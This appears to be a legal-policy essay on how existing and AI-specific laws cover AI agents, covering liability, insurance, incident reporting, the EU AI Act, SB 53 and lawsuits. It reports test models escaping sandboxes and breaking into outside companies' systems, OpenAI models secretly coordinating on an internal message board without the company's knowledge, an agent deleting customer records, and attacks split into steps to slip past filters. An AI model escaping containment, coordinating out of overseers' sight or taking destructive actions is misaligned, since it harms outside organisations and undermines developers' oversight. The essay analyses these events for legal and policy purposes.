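Medical device law, product liability and consumer protection mostly apply once a company offers something to the public, so they mostly don't cover a new model that its developer uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models. The versions they use will mostly be more capable than the public ones, and may have fewer safeguards.

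In 2026 such models affected outsiders anyway. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during security tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. The models were supposed to have no internet access during the tests, but they had it by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three affected organisations. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports three affected companies in Google's case, and Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports one in Meta's. OpenAI had already disclosed a separate breach, in which its models got out of a test by themselves and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

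No older American law specifically required the developers to isolate these tests, or anyone to inspect the isolation. Negligence law required reasonable care, but little settled practice shows what that means for a model told to break into computers. Other fields regulate dangerous work before anything is sold. A company generally needs the FDA's permission before it gives an unapproved drug to volunteers. A laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria has to register with the federal government, accept inspections and report an escape even if nobody falls ill.

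In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and containment requirements. She also asked who at the company may approve a test with reduced safeguards. A bank examiner might ask a similar question about an agent that refunds fees, but no examiner inspects AI developers.

Any such rule should regulate how a test is contained and leave the developer free to run it. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. If the law made such tests too difficult, developers would know less about their models when they released them.

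### Models with no declared use

A general chatbot can stay outside medical device law because its maker doesn't offer it for treating anyone. Other dangerous abilities go unexamined for the same reason. For example, a model sold as an office assistant might also be able to find unknown flaws in software, and a hospital's security team and an extortionist could give it the same request. Criminal law applies to the extortionist, and consumer law applies if the developer lied about the product, but neither requires anyone to find out before release how much the model would help an extortionist.

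Older law sometimes regulates a technology by what it can do. Export controls restrict some technology with military uses even if the maker sells it to civilians. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. So regulators can cover a general-purpose model without knowing what it will be used for. But export controls mostly govern which foreigners may have a technology, and they set no safety standard for its use at home. A domestic version would also need an agreed way to measure dangerous abilities, which is the problem the FDA faces with open-ended medical software.

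### People who are neither customers nor users

Suppose an AI company's model enters a bakery chain's ordering system during a test and copies some passwords. The bakery chain, which has never dealt with the AI company, pays investigators $80,000 to find out what happened.

| Possible claim | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Contract | The two companies have none |
| Consumer protection | The bakery wasn't a customer and relied on no advertisement |
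| Product liability | The developer hadn't sold the model, and the loss is purely financial |
| Negligence | Courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss |
| Anti-hacking statute | The loss is above the $5,000 minimum, but somebody must have intended the access |

A negligence claim can fail if the loss is only financial. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. California's supreme court ruled in 2019 that the businesses couldn't recover their lost income in negligence, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them. The bakery might have a stronger claim, since the model entered its own system, but it would have to persuade a court that copied passwords amount to more than a financial loss.

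The developer would probably pay the $80,000, because the publicity would hurt it more. Anthropic was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had managed to reach. But a victim that depends on the developer's goodwill has little bargaining power, and a developer might be less generous if the bill were $80 million.

Patients injured because a model disabled a hospital's equipment could sue for negligence even if they had never used the model. This gap therefore mainly concerns financial harm, which is also the most likely result of a computer intrusion. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a related gap in British criminal law. The Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and the firm asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

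### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, or 5% of the expected harm.

A safeguard that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it would be worth the money to society. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $0.25 billion. A developer that thought only about lawsuits would not buy it, even under strict liability and with a court that never made a mistake.

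The 0.1% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any model. The 5% doesn't depend on the 0.1%, because it is the company's value divided by the harm. The calculation may overstate how well liability law works, since it assumes that the courts still function after a $10 trillion disaster and that the victims can prove what caused it. Executives also have reasons besides lawsuits to avoid killing people, which may be strong but don't come from the law.

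#### What insurers will cover

Insurance could in theory make up for some of this, because an insurer can inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. CSIS points out that fire insurers founded the body that still writes many American fire codes. But insurers don't offer nearly enough cover for a catastrophe. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, which is 0.003% of $10 trillion. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

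Insurers are also withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. According to CSIS, state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Specialist policies generally cover no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. Insurers have too little data on past losses, and they can't see how a customer controls its AI. They also worry that one fault in a popular foundation model could cause thousands of policyholders to file claims at once.

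CSIS fears that these exclusions will slow adoption, since many businesses treat uninsurable activities as forbidden. That is plausible for a clinic or a wholesaler, but less so for the largest developers, which already operate with far less insurance than they might need. The exclusions could therefore restrain companies that use agents while hardly affecting those that build the most dangerous models.

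#### Punitive damages and compulsory cover

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. It would owe this money while it could still pay.

In the example, ordinary liability leaves $9.5 billion of expected harm that the developer doesn't bear. If there is a 10% chance that a smaller accident of the same kind reaches court, the punitive award would have to be $95 billion to cover that gap. If the smaller accident had caused $50 million of harm, the award would be 1,900 times the compensation. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, which suggests a limit of around $450 million here. Courts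 also usually require malice or recklessness, and a jury would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that didn't happen. American courts could therefore adopt only a weak version of the idea, although it has an advantage over a list of required safeguards because it would reward a company for reducing dangers no regulator had thought of.

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, as most states require of drivers. Compulsory cover of $50 billion would raise the money available to victims from $500 billion to $550 billion, still only 5.5% of the harm. The main benefit would be that the insurer, with $50 billion at stake, would have a strong reason to inspect the developer. However, a law can't make insurers sell such a policy. If they refused, the requirement would amount to a ban, and it would be more honest for a legislature that wanted a ban to vote for one directly.

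#### The nuclear model

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme for AI losses too large for private insurers, like the one it created for nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, their liability ends, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

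A shared fund gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety, which ordinary liability does not. But an AI fund would have few contributors, because only a handful of US companies build the most advanced models, while the country has more than 90 reactors. If six of those companies each pledged $20 billion, the fund would total $120 billion, or 1.2% of a $10 trillion loss. The limit on liability is a bigger concern. A company worth $500 billion that could lose no more than its $20 billion contribution would have less reason to be careful than it has now. The limit is easier to defend for reactors because a federal commission licenses and inspects them all, and AI developers have no such regulator.

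### Many agents at once

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models had, without the company's knowledge, been using an internal message board to help one another with tasks, according to Fortune (2026). One company ran all of those models, so it was clear whom to ask about them. Responsibility is harder to assign when agents belong to thousands of different people.

Suppose 40,000 customers of a regional bank let their agents keep their savings wherever they are safest, and the agents all read the same false rumour. At $50,000 each, they try to withdraw $2 billion within minutes. If the bank has $1.5 billion in cash, it is in serious trouble. Yet every customer authorised the transfer, and a tester examining any one agent would have found it sensibly cautious. The only wrongdoer is whoever started the rumour, and that person may never be found. Even without agents, customers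 of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

To handle this sort of problem, American stock exchanges generally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. They don't need to know who caused the fall or why trading programs are selling, so the same rule would work equally well on agents. Few other fields have a comparable rule, and nobody has the power to pause every agent that is moving deposits or cancelling restaurant reservations.

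### Near misses

General American law puts the duty to report a computer intrusion mainly on the victim. State laws require organisations to tell people when an intruder has taken certain personal data, and listed companies must disclose serious incidents that they suffer. This makes sense for criminal intruders, who are unlikely to report themselves, but it works badly when the intruder is a well-known company's test model and the victim hasn't noticed. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had detected anything. Hugging Face had detected an intrusion, and it told law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

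State AI laws do require developers to make reports. But Arnold and Llerena doubt that this duty covered the Hugging Face breach, and California found that the breach fell below its threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The developers therefore largely chose when to disclose the incidents. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and the company notified the organisations on 27 July, four days after it began looking. Google's incidents happened in May, and Sabin reports that Google confirmed them publicly in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Blunt Rochester had to ask Meta whether it had told any federal agency. Outside scrutiny was also voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is investigating under an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access but initially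 ran for only eight weeks.

Requiring companies to report what they find could also discourage them from looking. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had entered outside systems. If it had checked a random 1% of the runs, it would have missed all six about 94% of the time and had nothing to report. So a reporting duty needs a minimum standard for the search. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments, and would let some reports be combined and anonymised so that companies aren't punished for uncovering problems.

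CSIS suggests a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system, which lets pilots confidentially report mistakes that hurt nobody. Insurers could use its records to estimate how often incidents happen, which might bring some of them back into the market.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits tried to stretch a consumer statute to cover several of these gaps at once. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets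 courts order a company to stop them.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the defendants' own warnings. It cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. But Altman's remark predates everything OpenAI has built, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't forbid a business to do something its chief executive considers dangerous.

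The plaintiffs must first show that they may sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, California's supreme court ruled that a medical association could meet that test by showing it had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. The nonprofits can probably argue something similar if they did the work for their ordinary mission and not to prepare the lawsuit.

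To show that a practice is "unlawful" under this statute, the plaintiffs must also show that it violates some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post on the case, lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. No statute in force clearly forbids either. The intrusions into outside systems are a better candidate, but the plaintiffs would then have to meet the anti-hacking statute's intent requirement. A practice can be "unfair" without breaking another law, but California's courts disagree about the test for unfairness, and some require a link to a policy that the legislature has already adopted.

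The remedy may be the largest obstacle. Californian courts can decline to use this law where an order would make them do a regulator's work or settle complex economic policy. To freeze development, a judge would have to decide what counts as a new model, whether that includes a security update, and what evidence would end the freeze. The freeze would also leave every other developer free to continue, as would the orders that Florida and Texas want against OpenAI. A court would be more likely to grant a narrower order, such as one that bars a company from testing models' hacking abilities unless an outsider has checked that the test is isolated. That order would concern something that has already happened, and a judge could tell whether the company had obeyed it.

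Companies that slow down together may face the opposite claim. In September a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public support for a slower pace is far from proof of an agreement. But the threat of antitrust liability could discourage companies from making an agreement that the nonprofits would presumably welcome.

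### Can tort and criminal law do the job?

Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that consumer protection and product liability law can handle much of the danger while legislators debate. Anat Lior, a law professor, adds that courts don't always need to understand a system to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that alone may be enough. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its documents on the Hugging Face breach, which may lead to a case under existing law.

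General law also becomes stricter as accidents accumulate, even without new legislation. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, considers a criminal case very hard to prove if nobody could have anticipated what an agent did, but less hard if the operator had ignored earlier warnings. After the summer of 2026, no developer can easily claim that it never imagined a test model reaching the internet.

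Ryan Calo, another law professor, is more cautious. He told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful, so victims would have to prove negligence while standards of care are still forming. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. That seems right for accidents like the bakery's, if courts will compensate the loss. But negligence law does not help much with the $2 billion safeguard, because a developer whose maximum loss is 5% of the harm has too little reason to buy it, however well courts apply the law.

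Criminal law could in principle fill that gap, since an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company which disables safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks could be liable under the anti-hacking statute's recklessness provision. But that provision requires intentional access and applies "recklessly" only to the damage, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a defence. Keeping such records would make some developers think harder before a test, though a company could also keep them mainly to protect itself in court.

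## How well do laws written for AI cover agents?

Laws written for AI should fit agents better than the rules for bank models or medical devices do, but so far they do so only in part. Legislators drafted the best known of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, before agents were in wide use.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal was essentially a product safety law that banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones. Language models have no single use, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, Commission officials say that the Act's definitions are wide enough to cover agents, although agents are not a separate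 category. They call these views "only preliminary".

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift, or because its developer (the "provider" in the Act) intends it for a listed use such as hiring, credit scoring or education. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision.

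The list leaves out most of the ordinary commercial work given to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a detailed study of the Act, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Selling snacks, booking trips and tidying customer databases aren't listed uses, so the Act's duties on reliability wouldn't apply to an agent sold only for one of these purposes.

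General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under American medical device law, a company that says nothing about medical uses can usually avoid regulation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take nearly the opposite approach. If a developer presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't help a developer whose advertisements promote the excluded use. This is a better rule for agents, because a developer gains nothing by being vague. But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version won't bind courts.

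Suppose a café chain buys a general office agent, and the agent ranks 200 job applicants.

| What happened | Who probably has the developer's duties |
|---|---|
| The developer advertised the agent for "any office task" | The developer |
| The developer clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, and the café used the agent for hiring anyway | The café, because it changed the intended purpose |
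| The developer excluded hiring, the café asked the agent to "keep us fully staffed", and the agent decided to rank applicants | Unclear |

In the second case, the café has to manage the risks of a system it didn't build. A 2026 amendment normally requires the original developer to help, unless the developer clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use. In the third case, a regulator could reasonably say that the café used the agent for hiring. That argument gets weaker as the instruction gets more general, because the Act classifies a system by what people intend it for, and here the agent chose the task.

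Classifying uses of AI was difficult even before agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses.

### Accuracy, oversight and the delay

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must declare. But when an agent allocates scarce housing aid, an example from Gardhouse and colleagues, there is no single correct decision. Banks face the same problem under existing rules when they try to back-test a complaints agent, so writing a new law didn't remove it. The Act also requires robustness, which fits agents better because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. But the drafters were thinking mainly of technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems, and an agent that pursues the right goal by unacceptable means may have no technical fault.

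The duty on human oversight fits agents less well. People must be able to understand the system, override it and stop it "in a safe state". The café could stop its agent after 150 rejection letters had gone out, but it couldn't unsend them. The developer has to design these controls, while the café has to assign competent staff and follow the instructions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to put complex oversight measures into practice. This is a serious weakness because the deployer decides which accounts and tools an agent can use.

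None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would explain them were late. The National Law Review reports that the duties for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Waiting for the standards is reasonable, but it means hiring and credit agents are not subject to the duties for another 16 months. A ban on harmful manipulation already applies, and since August 2026 people have generally had to be told when they are dealing with an AI.

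### Rules for the underlying models

The rules that legislators added to the Act late suit agents better than the original ones. They cover general-purpose models whatever their declared use, and impose extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce those risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

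A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers that sign it must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must test models with tools attached, as an agent would use them, and consider whether a model might collude with other AI systems. Collusion is a realistic danger, since research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press.

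The Code still lets developers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate", though they have to justify the choice, and it offers little on how to stop an agent that is misbehaving. Many familiar safeguards, such as filters, work best against a single harmful request and may miss a hacker who splits an attack into 50 steps that each look harmless. The Act does not cover most of the companies that make the tools an agent uses.

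### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so people disagree about whether it covers the intrusions of summer 2026, which happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

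The Commission has gone further elsewhere, telling Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. It has also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. That criticism makes sense only if the Act covers at least some testing.

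The Act's text partly supports the Commission's view, because developers must assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale. But that view is hard to reconcile with the exemption when a developer never sells the model. If the official's narrower view prevails, the Act would apply after an escape, like liability law, and would not require anyone to inspect the test beforehand.

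### Who checks

Developers largely classify and assess their own systems, and few need an outside assessment. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises an agent if the same company made both the agent and its model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, restrict their sale and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models and concentrates on the risks from agents, has about 30. Gardhouse and colleagues found that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn between $52,000 and $109,000, about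 half what Britain's equivalent institute pays and far less than AI companies pay.

The AI Office has nonetheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's intrusions, then asked for more details on how many incidents there were and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has not announced a fine over the intrusions. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's main problem with agents is poor fit rather than scope. That is right for the high-risk duties, but the dispute over testing is about scope.

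### California and New York regulate the developer

The scope of California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does not depend on what an agent is for. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this simpler scope leaves out capable agents from smaller companies.

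A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 requires a developer's plan to cover models used only inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 is therefore much clearer than the AI Act about use before a model is sold. But developers write their own plans, so one that promises to have outsiders check the isolation of every hacking test must do it, while a competitor that promises less has fewer obligations.

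Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These definitions help explain why California decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. They would also exclude the incident in which a test model copied a bakery chain's passwords, since nobody was injured and the chain's $80,000 loss was far below the billion-dollar threshold.

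SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 13 minutes, but would need 11 days to earn enough to cover an AI Act fine of 3% of annual revenue. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may matter more than the penalty to a regulator that can't see inside the company.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's law. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter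 deadline helps only with incidents that meet the law's definition, which may still exclude an intrusion that injures nobody.

### Companion chatbots and Singapore's framework

Some legislatures have written much narrower laws. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

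These duties are easy to check because a tester can pose as a distressed teenager and see how the chatbot responds. A parent suing over a missing safeguard could rely on them without proving that the chatbot is a product. But the California law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations, which leaves out most agents. A personal assistant that books flights and also comforts its user after a divorce might be covered, since it isn't used only for exempt purposes.

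Singapore has done the most to write rules specifically for agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before using it, name the people responsible, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends human approval before risky or irreversible actions. Such approval might have saved the 8,000 customer records that the flower wholesaler's agent deleted.

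The framework's advice is more practical for a deployer than anything in the AI Act or SB 53, but the framework has only some of the five parts of a regime. Nobody inspects whether companies follow it, and they face no sanction for ignoring it, though a court might one day use it as evidence of what a careful company does.

### American federal plans

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month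 before the standards are ready.

An auditor inside the company could look at models before release. The Accord has no penalties, but the FTC or a state could argue that a company deceived its customers if it publicly promised an audit and didn't carry it out.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates then called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be very hard to prove about a model nobody has used yet. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

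The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, but a revenue threshold like California's would deal with much of that objection.

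Federal politicians have tried to weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, which is called preemption. Since the Democrats won both chambers in November, Congress is probably less likely to preempt state laws without replacing them with a federal standard. Preemption without a replacement would remove the only American statutes that clearly require developers to plan for the internal use of their models.

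### Which gaps each instrument closes

The table shows how well these instruments cover the six gaps in older American law: internal use, models with no declared use, harm to outsiders, harm too large to pay for, interacting agents, and near misses.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Gaps it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Models with no declared use; interacting agents, slightly; internal use, disputed |
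| AI Act, high-risk systems | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Models with no declared use, if the draft guidelines survive |
| SB 53 | In force | Internal use; models with no declared use; a few near misses |
| RAISE | Applies from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Companion chatbot laws | In force | None of the six |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | None by law |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal use, depending on the standards due in January |
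| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposed, under revision | Models with no declared use, weakly |
| Amodei's outline | Proposed | Internal use; models with no declared use |

Two gaps, harm to outsiders and harm larger than a company can pay for, do not appear in the last column. The AI Act gives victims no right to sue, and only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53's safety rules. A regulator could fine the developer whose model broke into the bakery chain's system, but the money would go to the state, and the bakery would still have to find its own way to recover the $80,000. None of the laws in force requires a developer to hold insurance or reserves against a catastrophe.

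## When should an old rule be stretched and when should a new one be written?

Laws written for AI have gaps too, so a new statute isn't automatically better than an old one. Lawyers also argued about whether to stretch old rules or write new ones for railways, lifts, photocopiers and the internet. Most of those disputes are over, which makes it easier to judge who was right.

### The law of the horse

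*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) makes the best-known case for old rules. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on internet law that their field was barely a subject of its own. He argued that a course on the "law of the horse" would teach students little, even though courts decide many cases about horses, because the general law of sales covers buying a horse and the general law of injuries covers being kicked by one. He thought the same was true of computer networks, and added that lawyers' predictions about new technology are "highly likely to be false".

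Easterbrook supported some new rules. He wanted the Copyright Act amended to make clear that sending a work over a network counts as distributing it, and he wanted property rights in internet domain names. People can bargain only if they know who owns what, so he favoured rules that made ownership clear and were easy to reverse if the legislature had got them wrong.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a fuller case for general law, partly because it treats harm the same way whether a person or a machine causes it. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a phone book that had printed a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The phone company could be liable for libel whether a person or a machine had made the mistake. On the same principle, a person can already sue if a chatbot falsely calls them a criminal, and a company has the same duty whether it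 uses staff or software.

General law also applies from the day a product appears, and courts have more than a century of decisions on what counts as reasonable care. Fathom, a nonprofit that wants experts to keep standards of care up to date, objects that judges and juries aren't experts and that rulings will come too late to give companies much guidance on current technology. Companies may indeed wait years to learn what their existing duty of care requires.

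Dickinson's best evidence that special laws age badly comes from early American lift statutes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, a slow walking pace. Minnesota required licensed operators in 1901, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and the operators' union in St Paul soon campaigned to keep unlicensed people out of the job. But the 1905 treatise he relies on also describes statutes requiring safety clutches and automatic doors, which he mentions only in a footnote. Those laws have aged much better. The ones that look silly now mostly regulated operators, whose job later disappeared, while people in lifts still need protection from falling.

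### Adjustments and contracts

Today's defenders of existing law mostly accept that it needs some changes. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) criticises "technological exceptionalism", the belief that each new technology is so different that it needs its own legal regime. He would apply to AI agents a rule that courts use when it is uncertain whether a doctor's mistake made a difference. Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss, and there is a 40% chance that a more careful developer would have prevented it. The usual test would give the victim nothing, because carelessness probably wasn't the cause, while the medical rule would give the victim 40% of the loss, or $40,000.

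Herbosch calls such changes a recalibration. But his proposal to treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect could make even careful developers pay victims very large sums, so a legislature might reasonably expect to vote on it. He accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly, which it has done since he wrote.

Practising lawyers often put more trust in contracts. Earl (2025), in *Agentic AI Is New—But We Already Have The Tools To Regulate It*, calls it a "fool's errand" to draft new law for every step in AI. If a shopping agent buys too much, Earl expects contracts between the companies involved to decide, at least initially, who bears the loss. That describes well what businesses will do, but contracts don't help a stranger whom an agent harms, and a consumer who clicks "accept" has no real chance to negotiate. Earl answers that regulators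 can push companies to include protective terms, but regulators need a rule that gives them the power to do so.

The Cato Institute suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator temporarily suspends a rule for some companies, often with other conditions. Utah did this for prescriptions. A sandbox can show whether an old rule is still worth having, but not what a missing rule would have prevented.

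### When the facts behind a rule change

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied to Easterbrook that old rules often depend on physical facts that nobody thought to write down. A law against selling pornography to children works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that the customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s couldn't tell, so the same law protected almost nobody online. Lessig argued that because people design software, a legislature can require a different design. He proposed a browser that would tell websites that the user was a minor and reveal nothing else.

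*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) describes four legal problems that new technology causes. It may create conduct that needs its own law, make it unclear how an old rule applies, leave a rule covering too much or too little, or remove the reason for a rule.

Courts can sometimes repair a poorly targeted rule. American courts used to admit a business record without its author's testimony only if the record was the original entry. Computers overwrite their records as they update them, so the original entry may not survive. Many courts changed the rule to accept printouts, and no special statute on computer evidence was needed.

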